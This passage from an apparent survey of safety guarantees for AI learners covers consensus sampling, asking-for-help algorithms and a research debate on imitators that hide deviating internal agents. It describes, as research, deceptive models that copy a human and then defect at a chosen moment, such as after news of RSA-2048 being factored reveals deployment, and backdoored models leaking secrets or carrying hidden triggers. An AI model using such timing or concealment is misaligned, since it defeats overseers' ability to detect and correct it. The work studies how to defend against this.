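2. Calculate the probability that each model gives to this output.
3. Accept the output with probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest of these, divided by the average of all $k$.
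4. If it is rejected, try again, and abstain after $R$ failures.

For every prompt and every set of harmful outputs, the probability of harm is at most $R$ times its average across the $s$ safest models. With $s=1$, the rule, like the imitator's rule, depends on the lowest probability that any model gives.

In one test, two of three sources produced ordinary images and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 prompts, and its abstention rate fell from 37% at $R=1$ to zero at $R=4$. Kalai and colleagues designed the test as a simple check of the mechanism, and zero failures in 30 prompts is consistent with a failure rate as high as 12%.

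The method abstains often unless the safe models give similar probabilities to the same outputs, and for long texts that overlap can shrink exponentially with length. The method also learns nothing from a demonstrator. A company could train several imitators of its clerk and combine them this way, but the guarantee would compare the result with the safest of those imitators, not with the clerk's own record.

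The newest theory in this line moves away from imitation. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that maximizes reward nearly all the time and hands control to trusted mentors in unfamiliar situations. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of $-L$ is possible, where $L$ is large. Once it has been receiving good rewards, it treats anything new as a risk of losing them. If its predicted value falls to $-1$ or below, a mentor takes over. A mentor also acts at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from the mentors' actions.

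For any event that a short program can recognise, a large enough $L$ ensures that the agent's own optimization never causes the event before a mentor has. The guarantee still assumes realizability, but now the true environment must be among the agent's models. The expected number of safety handovers grows with the logarithm of $1/w$, where $w$ is now the prior weight of that environment. This is much slower growth than the fourth power.

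However, that number also grows in proportion to $L$, and $L$ must double for each extra bit in the program that recognises the event. For a 100-bit program, $L$ must be about $10^{30}$ times an unspecified constant. The agent avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, and its mentors must stay safe even in situations it has created. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is not computable, and they leave computable approximations to future work.

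## How much help must a learner ask for to avoid catastrophe?

The Bayesian imitator that asks for help has to track every plausible policy, which no computer can do for a realistic task. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell propose a simpler way to decide when to ask, which is to measure how far the current situation is from those the mentor has already handled. They also work out how many questions the learner must ask to keep the total risk low over a whole run.

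### Multiplying the chances of survival

At each of $T$ steps, the learner sees an input, such as an invoice, and either acts or queries the mentor. Let $\mu_t(x,y)$ be the chance that action $y$ on input $x$ avoids catastrophe at step $t$, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. The chance of getting through the whole run is the product

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

The product is exact even if the risks at different steps are related, because each factor is conditional on survival up to that step. The learner's *regret* is the mentor's product minus the learner's. The learner never observes these chances, just as a company can see that it still has its reserve but not how close it came to losing it. It learns only from queries, each of which shows what the mentor does with one input.

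Learning theorists usually count a learner as successful if its *average* regret per step goes to zero as runs get longer. This standard is reasonable when later gains can make up for mistakes, but not when one mistake can end the run. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe, and a learner's risk per step depends on the planned length of the run.

| Risk per step | Total risk over 10,000 steps | Total risk over 1 million steps |
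|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt T$ | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| $1/T$ | 63% | 63% |
| $1/T^{1.5}$ | 1% | 0.1% |

The risk per step goes to zero in every row, but the total risk goes to zero only in the last row. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require both the total regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help to go to zero as $T$ grows. The total regret can't shrink during a run, so a company that plans a longer run must make the learner more careful from the first step.

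This goal means little if the mentor is likely to fail. A clerk with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster on each invoice would almost certainly cause a disaster in 100 million invoices, so even a reckless learner would have almost no regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe. They also prove the same limits for the sum of the chances, which suits this clerk better. If the company can survive individual disasters, then on average the clerk would cause 100 and the learner at most 100 plus an amount that goes to zero.

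### Why asking rarely can be fatal

Without further conditions on the mentor's policy, no learner can guarantee that it will avoid catastrophe while asking for help on a vanishing share of inputs. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if this share goes to zero, the learner's worst-case regret goes to 1, even if it knows in advance which inputs will arrive. In that worst case, the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the learner is almost certain to cause it.

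In the proof, each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two possible actions. The range is divided into many equal sections, and a separate coin toss for each section decides which action is perfectly safe there. The other action's risk rises steadily from zero at the section's edges to a peak in the middle. The learner can't use what it learns about one section to judge the others.

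Suppose a run has 100 million steps, 10,000 queries and a million sections. The learner never queries in at least 99% of the sections, and there it picks the wrong action half the time on average. If the wrong action's risk rises by 1 per unit of distance, it peaks at one in two million and averages one in four million. Over about 50 million wrong choices, the risks add up to about 12, so the learner's chance of survival is roughly four in a million.

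The number of sections has to be well above the number of queries and well below the number of steps. With few sections, the learner could ask about each one. With as many sections as steps, the peaks would be so low that even a learner that was always wrong would avoid catastrophe at least 61% of the time.

### Two conditions that make help sufficient

The mentor in that proof follows a million unrelated rules. To exclude such cases, Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. They allow two versions of this condition.

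- The class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*. This is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent who picks the inputs can force on the best possible learner, if the learner sees the right answer after each guess.
- The class has a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs to which its policies can give every possible combination of answers. The inputs must also be *smoothed*, meaning that the opponent picks only a probability distribution for each input, and no set of inputs is more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under a uniform distribution.

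The clerk in the earlier example pays only invoices below some cutoff. The class of cutoff rules has a VC dimension of 1, because no cutoff rule refuses the smaller of two invoices and pays the larger. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an opponent can always pick an amount between the largest invoice known to be paid and the smallest known to be refused, then declare the learner's guess wrong. Smoothing prevents this, because the opponent can't keep hitting an ever narrower gap.

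The other premise is *local generalization*. If $\pi$ is the mentor's policy, then for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi(x'))\big|\;\le\;L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

In words, using the mentor's action for $x'$ on the input $x$, instead of the mentor's action for $x$, changes the risk by at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$. The same bound holds with $2L$ in place of $L$ if the mentor always takes the safest action and the risk of each action changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance.

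Without local generalization, a simple policy class is not enough for a learner to avoid catastrophe while rarely asking for help. Suppose the mentor takes a different action only for inputs in one narrow range, and any departure from the mentor is fatal. A learner that rarely asks will probably not discover the range before making a fatal mistake.

### How the learner decides

The algorithm starts with a finite list of candidate policies that approximates the class, all with equal weight.

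1. On each step, query the mentor with a small fixed probability, and lower the weights of the candidates that got the answer wrong.
2. Otherwise, draw a candidate at random in proportion to its weight and see which action it proposes.
3. Look for a remembered input within a distance $r$ on which the mentor took *that same action*. If there is one, take the action.
4. If there isn't, query the mentor and remember the answer.

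The weights come from Hedge, a standard learning method that keeps the number of wrong proposals low. The distance check limits the added risk from each wrong proposal to $Lr$, because the mentor took the same action on an input at most $r$ away. The total added risk is therefore at most $Lr$ times the number of wrong proposals.

Let $n$ be the number of features that describe an input. With the settings that Plaut, Zhu and Russell choose, the limit on wrong proposals grows as $T^{1/(2n+1)}$ while $r$ shrinks as $T^{-2/(2n+1)}$. Apart from constants and logarithms, this gives

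$$\text{regret}\;\approx\;T^{-1/(2n+1)},\qquad \text{queries}\;\approx\;T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}.$$

The share of steps on which the learner asks for help is then the square root of the regret, so at 1% regret it asks on 10% of steps. Reaching that point takes a million steps with one feature, 10 billion with two and $10^{42}$ with ten. At ten million invoices a day, 10 billion steps would take about three years.

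For inputs with a single feature, Plaut, Zhu and Russell also give an algorithm with explicit constants, which works even if an opponent picks every input. Suppose the clerk with a cutoff faces 100 million invoices, the amounts are rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $L$ is 1. The learner divides the range into a million intervals, asks about the first invoice in each and reuses the answer. After 100 invoices in an interval, it splits the interval in half. It keeps using the earlier answer in the half that contains the earlier query, and asks again only in a half without one.

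Only the interval that contains the cutoff can produce wrong answers, and each adds at most one in a million to the risk. After every split, the cost of a wrong answer halves. The total added risk is therefore at most

$$100\times10^{-6}\times\big(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\cdots\big)=\text{2 in 10,000},$$

and the learner asks about at most 5% of the invoices.

### Earning reward when mistakes are permanent

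In the results so far, the learner's actions don't affect which inputs arrive next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction. It compares the total reward the learner earns with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Under many earlier definitions, the learner only has to do well from wherever it has ended up, so a learner that bankrupts the company on its first day can still count as optimal afterwards.

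Plaut and colleagues consider a learner whose added risk, summed over the run, is at most $R$ for every admissible definition of catastrophe. They prove that if rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, the learner's total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most $(T+1)R$. This is because drifting into situations the mentor would not have reached can count as a catastrophe, so a limit on $R$ also limits the drift. Drift reduces reward by at most one per step. If $R$ goes to zero, so does the average shortfall per step.

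Plaut and colleagues' learner still checks distances before it acts. Local generalization now also requires that the mentor's actions for two similar situations lead to similar probabilities of what happens next. The limits on the shortfall and on the number of queries both grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, which they call only barely sublinear when $n$, the number of features, is large. With ten features, it takes about $10^{44}$ steps to bring the limits on the average shortfall and the share of queries down to 1%. They suggest that starting from recorded demonstrations could help a lot, because the learner would no longer have to cover the whole space of situations with queries.

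*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) assumes a finite number of situations, actions and hypotheses, but needs no measure of distance. Each hypothesis describes both the world and the advisor. The advisor must never take an action that permanently lowers what can be achieved, and must take a long-term optimal action with some minimum probability. The learner repeatedly draws a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy under it. It takes an action itself only if every hypothesis it still considers gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. Otherwise, it delegates the step to the advisor. It discards hypotheses that become too improbable.

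Unlike the learners that only copy a mentor, Kosoy's learner can far outperform its advisor. If no action is fatal, the advisor can even act at random, and the learner still approaches the best possible reward. It also delegates rarely, and planning 10,000 times further ahead requires only about ten times as many delegations.

The number of hypotheses $N$ is the main obstacle. Ignoring an unspecified constant, the worst-case bound on regret is uninformative until the planning horizon exceeds $N^6$ steps, or $10^{18}$ for a thousand hypotheses. Kosoy's premise about the advisor is also stricter. If the clerk advising the learner has even a one-in-a-million chance of sending the reserve to a fraudster, the learner can classify that transfer as safe because the clerk might make it.

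The reward guarantee for Ebtekar and Cohen's pessimistic agent has no term for the number of features. On all but roughly $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps, the agent's prospects are at least about as good as under its best mentor. They measure those prospects from the situation the agent has already reached, so the guarantee doesn't account for earlier irreversible losses. They address preventing such losses in a separate theorem on unprecedented events.

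Sometimes no mentor is available. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) instead let the learner abstain without penalty. Acting can gain at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the outcome changes gradually with distance from a familiar input on which acting is known to be beneficial. They prove that a learner that always acts on its first input, however unfamiliar, can have an infinite expected loss. If every input is far from the familiar one, no learner can reliably find out when acting is worthwhile.

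Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted region and stops acting where the evidence shows harm. Its average regret goes to zero when inputs come independently from a fixed distribution. But it has to learn by trying, so its total loss does not necessarily go to zero.

### Do similar situations call for similar actions?

Plaut and colleagues defend local generalization with a medical example. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on two X-rays probably indicate a similar risk of cancer. They argue that if the risk does jump at 3 mm, the two cases are not really similar, and a better description would place them far apart.

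This reply makes the assumption easier to satisfy but makes distance harder to measure. The learner does not need to know $L$ or the full description, but it must compute the right distances. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which remains a major open problem. For the earlier pair of invoices that differ in one digit of the account number, computing the right distance would take much of the clerk's knowledge.

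A large $L$ can also allow for sudden changes in risk, but it weakens the safety guarantee. Suppose paying an invoice that exceeds the clerk's cutoff by a thousandth of the range is certain to cause a disaster. $L$ must then be at least 1,000, and the limit on added risk in the cutoff example rises from 2 in 10,000 to 20%. To bring that limit back to 2 in 10,000, the learner would need about 32 million intervals. The limit on queries would then exceed the number of invoices, so the learner might have to ask about nearly all of them.

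Local generalization, like smoothness, is more plausible for robots. But a camera image contains thousands of numbers, and the guarantees are useless when $n$ is that large. So the learner needs a short description of the scene that still includes everything relevant to safety.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) suggests that learned descriptions can fail in this way. The experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent trained to collect a coin can learn to run to the end of the level instead. Letting the agent ask a supervisor for help consistently improved its performance. However, when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. Trinh and Nguyen found signs that the internal state did not represent the coin. A distance computed from that state would make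 a level with the coin in a new place look familiar, so the learner would act without asking.

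## Does a close fit to human behaviour rule out a hidden agent inside the imitator?

A learner that fails to notice an unfamiliar situation acts wrongly by mistake. Some researchers worry about a worse failure, in which part of a learned program understands the situation but acts differently from the human to serve another aim. Such a *deviating internal agent* would copy the human most of the time and choose when to deviate.

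Past records can't show whether an imitator contains one. Suppose candidate A is the payments clerk's true policy, and candidate B matches A exactly until the millionth invoice, when it sends the reserve to a new account. Before that invoice, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{\text{weight of }B}{\text{weight of }A}=\frac{\text{prior weight of }B}{\text{prior weight of }A}\times\prod_{t}\frac{B(a_t)}{A(a_t)},$$

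and every factor in the product is 1. However many records the company collects, the ratio stays where it started. The company needs either a learner that favoured A over B before it saw any data, or a rule for what to do when A and B disagree.

B needs only a simple counter inside it, but an agent matters because it can choose when to fail. The 2021 essay *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* points out that rare errors can be catastrophic if something selects them to do harm rather than leaving them to chance. An imitator with a small average error can still fail completely on one invoice in a million, and an agent could save that failure for the invoice that matters most. The theorems would still be true, but their premise that the imitator closely matches the clerk would be false, because the imitator would be vastly more likely than the clerk to take one particular action.

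### How many questions would expose every deviating candidate?

The Bayesian imitator that asks for help is protected if the clerk's true policy is among its leading candidates. A deviating candidate can then make it ask the clerk, but can't make it send the reserve. Michael Cohen announced this result in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research (michaelcohen, 2021). *Inner alignment* is Evan Hubinger's name for the problem of making a learned program pursue the aim its developers trained it for. Much of the discussion that followed was about how many questions the imitator would need to ask.

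Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, opened with a hard case in which a learner has $N$ candidates, only one of them right, and faces $N$ decisions that could each be catastrophic. At one of these decisions, all the wrong candidates propose the same catastrophic action, and the learner doesn't know in advance which decision it is. Cohen replied with a simpler version of the difficulty, in which each wrong candidate copies the human except at one step, which is different for each candidate. A question at that step exposes only that candidate, so exposing all the wrong ones takes $N-1$ questions. With a million equally weighted candidates, that is 999,999 questions, whereas the error bound for ordinary Bayesian prediction grows only with $\ln N$, about 14 here. Cohen agreed that the number of questions could grow in proportion to $N$, and said the bound he had proved was worse than that.

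He expected learning to start much faster than this, because most wrong candidates are wrong about almost everything, so a single paragraph of human writing would refute at least half of them. Christiano accepted that this would hold for a while. They disagreed about the later stage, when every remaining candidate can predict the human but some deviate anyway.

Vanessa Kosoy then sketched a rule whose overhead depends on how much weight the deviating candidates have. In the simplest version, there are two actions, 0 and 1, and each candidate predicts one of them with certainty. The true candidate has prior weight at least $\delta$, so the learner discards every candidate with weight below $\delta$. The deviating candidates have total weight at most $\varepsilon$. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the total weights of the surviving candidates that predict 0 and 1.

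- If $p_0>p_1+\varepsilon$, output 0.
- If $p_1>p_0+\varepsilon$, output 1.
- Otherwise, ask the human and strike out every candidate that was wrong. (If all the survivors agree, there is no need to ask, because the true candidate is one of them.)

Deviating candidates can supply at most $\varepsilon$ of either total. If one total leads by more than $\varepsilon$, the honest candidates alone would have given the same answer. Kosoy assumes that following the honest candidates is safe.

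The number of questions is also limited. The learner asks only when the two totals differ by at most $\varepsilon$. While the surviving weight is at least $2\varepsilon$, each question therefore removes at least a quarter of it. Once the weight falls below $2\varepsilon$, each question still removes at least one candidate with a weight of $\delta$ or more, so at most $2\varepsilon/\delta$ questions remain. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\delta$ equal to one in a million, there are at most 22 questions in the first stage and 2,000 in the second.

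Christiano agreed that this settles the number of questions for a human who never acts at random. For a human who sometimes does, he expected the number to grow with the square of $\varepsilon/\delta$, because a deviating candidate could shift the probabilities slightly without ever clearly contradicting the human's behaviour. But he thought there was a significant probability that $\varepsilon/\delta$ is $2^{100}$ or more. Even at ten million questions a day, $2^{100}$ questions would take about $3\times10^{20}$ years.

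### Would deviating candidates wait for a better moment?

Cohen doubted that deviating candidates would spread out their deviations. Some moments are far better than others for doing damage, and one question rules out all the candidates that deviate at the same moment. Spreading out would use up the imitator's questions, but most of the benefit would go to other candidates with other aims. Christiano replied that a capable agent wouldn't deviate when the imitator was almost certain to ask. If a billion capable candidates faced an imitator with a billion questions, the imitator would lose at least as much as it could lose at the billionth-best opportunity. Cohen answered that the imitator decides whether to ask *after* comparing the candidates' predictions, so the deviation itself triggers the question.

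Hubinger suggested a more patient plan, in which the deviating candidates copy the human perfectly until the true policy drops out of the leading set, and then all deviate at once. This works only if the true policy is missing from the leading set to begin with. Perfect copying can't push it out, because candidates that make identical predictions keep the same relative weights.

Koen Holtman described such a case in the comments on michaelcohen's post. There are 10 billion candidates with equal weight, and all of them match the human until a particular moment, when all but the true policy deviate in the same way. If the threshold $\alpha$ is $10^{-4}$, the leading set holds only 10,000 candidates. With ties broken at random, the chance that the true policy is included is one in a million. If it is left out, the imitator detects no disagreement at that moment and carries out the deviation.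 If $\alpha$ is below $10^{-10}$, all the candidates are in the set and the true policy blocks the deviation.

Even with the right $\alpha$, deviating candidates control when the imitator asks for help. Kosoy's sketch assumes that asking is always safe, and *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* treats the failure of this assumption as the likely deal-breaker. A candidate could make a self-driving car ask for help during an emergency manoeuvre, or choose a time when the human would answer badly. The company can't avoid this by keeping the system in a safe test environment until the questions stop, because there is no computable limit on how long that takes when the candidates are arbitrary programs. The objection is less serious for a clerk's office, where an invoice can usually wait for an answer.

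Hubinger's main reservation was about how engineers train networks in practice. The theorem applies to an imitator that compares all the leading candidates, while ordinary training produces one network that fits the data. A company can train several, but Hubinger cited evidence that networks from the same process behave similarly, so they might also deviate together. Kosoy proposed training a system in artificial environments to recognise when it should ask. Hubinger answered that a useful system will also need real text, from which it can tell whether it is still in training. For example, it could wait for news of the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. Trainers couldn't produce that news as a test without factoring the number themselves.

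### Is a deviating model more complicated than an honest one?

The size of $\varepsilon/\delta$ depends on how the learner weights its candidate models. If each extra bit of length halves a model's weight, a deviating model that is 100 bits shorter than the honest one gets $2^{100}$ times as much weight. For models a trillion bits long, 100 bits is one part in ten billion of the length. Christiano saw no reason to expect the two lengths to be that close.

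Cohen's best guess was that an honest model is shorter than one that deviates. To pass for the human, a deviating model must compute what the human would do, and it must also compute when and how to deviate. Removing the second part leaves an honest model. Christiano objected that part of a program can be longer than the program itself, because a short program can search for a longer one and then run it. He thought Cohen's claim was clearly wrong with unlimited computation and probably wrong for smaller models too, though he wanted someone to study smaller models more seriously.

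An honest model could use the same kind of search, so it matters how many bits it takes to aim the search at accurate prediction instead of something else. Hubinger offered a toy comparison of two planners that are identical except for their goals, so they differ in length only by as much as their goals do. Almost any goal will do for the deviating planner, since an agent with any long-term aim has a reason to behave well in training. The honest planner needs the full intended goal, which may be complicated. This argument is strong for a system meant to pursue everything people value. It seems weaker for an imitator, because the goal of giving the right probability to the human's next action is short to state.

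*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* also argues that no one can show that deviating models are much longer than honest ones. People plan and pursue goals, so a model that predicts people already contains a description of planning and goals, which a deviating agent could reuse. A model of text about the whole world may also contain a description of how engineers train models. A short piece of added code might turn any honest model into a deviating one. Favouring fast programs doesn't clearly help either, because a program can spread the computation needed to deviate over a long run.

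Suppose the added code takes 20 bits. Cohen is then right that the honest model is shorter, and each deviating version has only about a millionth of the honest model's weight. But there are about a million possible 20-bit additions, so if most of them worked, the deviating versions would together weigh about as much as the honest model. Kosoy's rule could handle that with a few extra questions. For deviating models to outweigh the honest one by a factor like $2^{100}$, at least one of them must have a much shorter description than the honest model.

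### Simulated beings who want to change a prediction

Christiano argued in 2016 that a deviating explanation could be the shorter one. His argument concerns a learner that considers every possible program and halves a program's weight for each extra bit, a weighting called the Solomonoff prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* summarizes the core of the argument as the claim that many of these programs contain agents with preferences, and that these agents will try to influence the predictions of anyone who uses the prior.

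1. A short program simulates a universe with simple laws, and intelligent beings evolve there.
2. They realise that someone elsewhere may be using programs like theirs to make predictions.
3. They broadcast data that matches what such a predictor has seen, so that their universe looks like a good explanation of it.
4. At an important moment they broadcast something false, which leads the predictor's users to serve the beings' interests.

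The true explanation of the clerk's records has to describe the laws of physics and then locate this clerk and office within the universe, which takes many bits. The beings would target only places where somebody exploitable bases important decisions on predictions. That leaves fewer places to choose from, so an explanation that includes the beings might take fewer bits.

Cohen and Hutter reply that whatever list of important places the beings would use, a program can draw from the list directly and leave out the beings. It then doesn't need to describe their universe or their decision to spend effort on an extremely abstract payoff. If the explanation with the beings really were shorter, we should also believe that some demon had been feeding us our own observations all our lives. (Kosoy made a similar argument in 2021 and then withdrew it.)

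When Cohen raised these objections in 2021, Christiano answered that a civilization with billions of years to study the problem could work out which features of its universe an outside program might read as output, and control many of them at once. An ordinary camera can do neither. Cohen countered that nothing inside a universe reveals which of its features someone outside is reading, so even an intelligent civilization that worked hard at the problem could only guess. Who is right depends on the lengths of programs that nobody can write down. Cohen and Hutter note that Christiano considers the argument only possibly correct for the systems people will actually build. No network in use could simulate a universe in which a civilization evolves.

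### Learning to plan from someone who plans

David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) gives a reason that doesn't require simulated universes. People make decisions partly by planning, so a flexible model that learns to imitate their decisions will probably learn to plan, but it is unlikely to plan exactly as people do. If a person plans only a limited time ahead, or cares about a goal only up to a point, the model might learn a simpler version without those limits. Such an agent may seek power and resources because they help with almost any goal. Krueger was unsure how much this matters, and suggested that the errors might be harmless or that developers might choose models that can't plan in this way.

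Cohen and Hutter answer that unlimited planning looks nothing like human behaviour. A clerk who negotiates discounts still goes home at five, while an unlimited planner would keep negotiating all night or take over the supplier. The model has to fit all the records, and it would be strange if the best fit used human planning in most situations and perfect planning in a few. If a small change to the model would improve the fit, they expect training to make that change.

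This reply is convincing where the records include times when a person could have gone further and didn't. It doesn't cover cases where the limit never affected what the person did. If the clerk has only had access to one account, his records contain little evidence of how he would use a thousand, and both kinds of planner may fit them equally well.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that a system which can simulate a person planning must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this but think it proves little. A planning routine takes a goal, a set of possible actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan. Suppose the imitator uses such a routine to work out which emails a person would write to get a computer built. The result is a set of values in memory, and nobody has shown why any part of the imitator would then carry out the plan.

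### Would an internal agent know that it is in training?

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes the deviating agent that researchers discuss most. In its scenario, training produces a network with a planning agent inside it. The agent believes it runs on a computer on Earth, that wrong outputs during training will lead to changes in its parameters, and that its outputs after training will affect the world. It therefore imitates the human well until training ends, so that its goal survives, and then pursues that goal. The paper argues only that this might happen. Its examples come from reinforcement learning, though Hubinger has said the argument applies to any kind of machine learning.

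Cohen and Hutter object that an imitator's training gives an internal agent no reason to hold those beliefs. The agent exists only because it helps the network predict, and anything that happens after a prediction is irrelevant to that. It has seen the world affect the network's inputs but has never seen the network affect the world. In the simplest model that fits this experience, the agent's choices affect a short computation that ends with the prediction. To believe that its choices also affect the Earth, the agent must add a component to the model specifying how, and no past observation supports doing so.

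Cohen and Hutter use the same reasoning against an argument Yudkowsky made in 2008. He argued that good prediction may require choices about what to attend to, and that a part of the predictor that makes those choices might want to seize all the world's computers to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part would have no reason to think its choices affect anything outside the computation. A computation can in principle affect the outside world through physical side effects of the hardware, but engineers build computers to prevent this. An agent that doesn't know of an outside world it can change also has no reason to look for a first chance to change it.

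Cohen and Hutter add that the agent could not protect itself from training. Another part of the network must compute what the human would do, so the agent's only useful job during training is to approve that part's output. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually replace the agent with the constant or put its parameters to better use. The agent can't prevent this by behaving well, because it has only one acceptable choice, and making that choice gives it no control over how thousands of parameters change. Cohen and Hutter admit that this argument is not conclusive and that it depends on the network's design. If the agent and the imitating part share parameters, for example, they expect the agent's abilities to degrade more indirectly, as an unused skill does when training concentrates on another.

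The objection about beliefs is persuasive for a network that has seen only invoices, but a language model learns from text that explains how developers train language models and what they use them for. In comments on michaelcohen's post, Hubinger makes the related point that almost any access to the internet's text would let a model work out whether it is in training. Cohen and Hutter could answer that knowing about training is different from believing that one's own choices affect it. That is a gap in Hubinger's argument, but a smaller one for a model that already predicts what people write about AI systems like itself.

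The objection about self-protection depends on how strongly training acts on parts of the network that don't raise the loss. If the agent always says "yes" on the training data, removing it lowers the loss little or not at all, and a large network may have enough spare capacity to keep it. Neither objection covers a system that developers train first to imitate and then by reinforcement. In the second stage, the system's outputs have consequences that affect the reward, and Cohen and Hutter limit their reassurance to imitators.

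### Sampling only where several models agree

If nobody can show that a given network is honest, a company can look for a guarantee that holds even if a few networks are dishonest. Consensus sampling, Kalai and colleagues' method for combining $k$ models of which $s$ are safe, has such a guarantee. It adapts a 2023 method by Vyas, Kakade and Barak for preventing image and text generators from reproducing copyrighted works. They trained separate models on separate parts of the data, so that a work in only one part could influence only one model, and then sampled only where the models agreed.

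For an output $y$, let $f(y)$ be the average of the probabilities that the $k$ models give it, and $g(y)$ the average of the $s$ lowest. Each round draws from a random model and accepts the output with probability $g(y)/f(y)$, so the chance that a round returns $y$ is

$$f(y)\times\frac{g(y)}{f(y)}=g(y).$$

For instance, a company trains three imitators of the clerk and assumes that two are safe. The third always sends the reserve to a fraudster when it processes one particular invoice.

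| Action | Imitator 1 | Imitator 2 | Imitator 3 | Average of the two lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Phone the supplier | 0.199999 | 0.099999 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Send the reserve | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.000001 |

A company that picked an imitator at random would lose its reserve on this invoice one time in three. One round of consensus sampling has a one-in-a-million chance of sending the reserve. The third imitator can still block actions, so a round now returns one only 45% of the time.

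The general proof uses the fact that, for any output $y$, the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities is no higher than the average over the $s$ safest models. Adding up $g(y)$ over all harmful outputs therefore gives at most $r$, the average risk of the $s$ safest models. The method runs for at most $R$ rounds, so its total risk of returning something harmful is at most $R\,r$. This limit applies to each prompt separately, so it holds on a one-in-a-million invoice as well as on an ordinary one, as long as at least $s$ of the models are safe on that prompt.

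Let $Z$ be the sum of $g(y)$ over all outputs, which measures how much the models overlap. A round fails with probability $1-Z$, so the method abstains with probability

$$(1-Z)^R.$$

With $R=100$ and $Z=0.05$, the method abstains about 0.6% of the time. Its risk is also at most $r/Z$, however many rounds it runs, because that is the limit for a version that never gives up. Combining the two results gives the following limits.

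| Overlap $Z$ | Rounds $R$ | Abstains | Highest risk, relative to the safe models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 60% | 8 times |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.6% | 20 times |
| 0.001 | 100 | 90% | 95 times |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 37% | 632 times |

Kalai and colleagues prove that no other rule can improve on both the abstention rate and the worst-case factor. They also tested the method on random 64-bit strings, combining two harmless sources with one that hid a secret message. The method suppressed longer secrets more strongly, because harmless sources rarely produce them by accident.

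### What agreement can't provide

The main practical difficulty is that safe models may overlap very little. Suppose two safe models make a series of independent choices between two equally good wordings, and one chooses the first wording 60% of the time and the other 40%. After 100 choices, the models overlap by at most 13%. After 1,000, the overlap is less than two in a billion, even though both models are safe. Real models may overlap more, since a good model tends to follow conventions already used in the text. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to suit short or tightly constrained answers, such as yes-or-no decisions. The clerk's choice between paying, phoning and refusing fits that description. Kalai and colleagues also suggest that large models could give hints to a small trusted model that writes the final text.

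The limit on harm holds even if only one model is safe ($s=1$), but a single hostile model can then make the method abstain every time. To limit abstention as well, Kalai and colleagues need a majority of the models to be safe and to overlap. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by at least 0.2, the method abstains with probability at most $0.9^R$.

The assumption that $s$ models are safe must hold on the prompt where a deviation occurs. To break this assumption, someone planting a hidden trigger has to plant the same one in more than $k-s$ models. Training each imitator on different clerks would help against one malicious clerk, because only one imitator would learn that clerk's habits. It would help much less if the usual way of training networks tended to produce deviating agents, since several imitators might then deviate on the same prompt. Kalai and colleagues raise a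 similar problem with *jailbreaks*, prompts that bypass a model's safety training, since the same jailbreak often works on many models.

Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. A hostile model's influence on one response amounts to choosing a number between 1 and $R+1$, so each response can leak at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits of secret information. For $R=100$ this is 6.7 bits, but 1,000 responses could leak about 6,700 bits. If harm requires ten responses together, the factor $R$ can apply to each, for a worst case of $R^{10}$.

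### A version that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) presents a variant that never abstains. If all $R$ rounds fail, it goes back to the rejected outputs and keeps those that had the highest chance of acceptance. Among these, it returns the one to which the more confident models give the most probability. The limit on risk becomes

$$R\,r+(1-Z)^R\,\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the probability that this fallback returns something harmful.

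The extra term makes the multiplicative limit partly additive. With $R = 100$ and $Z = 0.05$, if the safe models cause one disaster per million tasks, the first term allows at most 100 disasters per million. The second allows up to 5,900 more, even if the safe models never cause any. The paper treats the second term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as $R$ grows. But with an overlap of $Z = 0.001$, $(1-Z)^R$ is still 0.90 after 100 rounds.

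In the paper's experiments, which used simulated unsafe models, the variant had an average "safe rate" of 77%, compared with 13% for the original method. The safe rate is the share of all results that come from a safe model, so abstaining lowers it, and the original abstained 76% of the time. Unsafe models produced about 12% of the original's results and 23% of the variant's, so the variant passed on an unsafe model's output about twice as often. A company that can send unanswered invoices to the clerk would do better to let the system abstain.

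## What remains of the guarantee when outputs are conditioned, filtered or selected?

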